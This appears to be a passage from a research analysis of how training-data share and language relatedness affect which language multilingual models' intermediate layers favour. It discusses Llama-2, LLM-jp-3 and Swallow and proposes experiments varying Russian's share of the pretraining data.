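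Another experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained without English and measured how well they predicted English text. The share of Slavic languages had a correlation of 0.85 with the English results, compared with 0.81 for Germanic languages, the group English belongs to, and 0.79 for Romance ones. These correlations can't show which group helped, because the experiment varied the balance between languages with a lot of text and languages with little, so the shares of all three groups would have tended to rise and fall together.

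Prediction error doesn't show which language the intermediate layers are closest to, either here or in the English runs. Russian may help a model predict Ukrainian because the two languages share tokens, which matter most near the input and output. The intermediate states could still be closer to English. In Schäfer and colleagues' English–French runs, the rarer language benefited slightly from unequal shares, even though these hardly changed the similarity of the hidden states.

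The models trained on both English and Russian would be the most useful to probe. The two languages have equal shares of the training data, so their shares couldn't explain any consistent difference between Ukrainian and Afrikaans input. However, these models weren't trained on Afrikaans, so a new training run would have to add it or another small language related to English. It would also need a language such as Thai for the output.

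### Whether relatedness can outweigh share

Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that relatedness can matter when two languages have similar shares, but not that it can outweigh a large difference in share. In LLM-jp-3, Japanese leads English in share by only 0.06 on the simple model's logarithmic scale. With β = 1 and no intercept, a similarity term just above 0.06 would put English ahead on French input.

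Llama-2 puts an upper limit on the effect of relatedness. Its intermediate layers gave Japanese words almost no probability even on Chinese prompts, so relatedness doesn't replace share altogether. But English's lead over Japanese in share was 6.8 on the same scale, so relatedness could multiply the odds of a related language by several hundred and still leave English ahead.

English also stayed ahead of Japanese in Swallow, which could narrow this range if we knew how much weight to give each stage of its training. Over all of Swallow's training, English has 9 to 20 times the share of Japanese, depending on the tokenizer used for counting. On that basis, the similarity term for Chinese prompts would have to be below about 2 to 3. If the final training stage matters more, Japanese has the larger share, and something other than share must explain English's lead.

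Relatedness might also matter only among languages that already have enough data. A model can't use Russian as an anchor if it has barely learned any Russian. To test this, a researcher could keep English at 60% and the amount of Ukrainian fixed, and vary Russian at the expense of the remaining languages. The table shows Russian's predicted dominance over English for Ukrainian input, assuming no other candidate languages and no intercept.

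| Russian share | Share and relatedness both count | Relatedness counts above a 5% share | Only relatedness counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 5% | 82% |
| 2% | 13% | 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 43% | 95% | 82% |
| 30% | 69% | 95% | 82% |

The second column uses β = 1 and a similarity term of 1.5 in favour of Russian. The third gives Russian 20 times the weight of English once Russian's share passes 5%, and one-twentieth of the weight below that. The last column keeps the similarity term of 1.5 but sets β to zero. The size of the similarity term and the 5% cut-off are arbitrary.

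Runs with Russian at 2% and 10% of the pretraining data would be the most informative. At 2%, Russian should lead only if share has no effect. At 10%, it should lead by a wide margin if it has passed the cut-off, but stay slightly behind English if share and relatedness both matter. The test should include only words that the model can translate correctly into Russian. Otherwise, an apparent cut-off might only mark the point at which the model has learned enough Russian vocabulary for the probe to detect.
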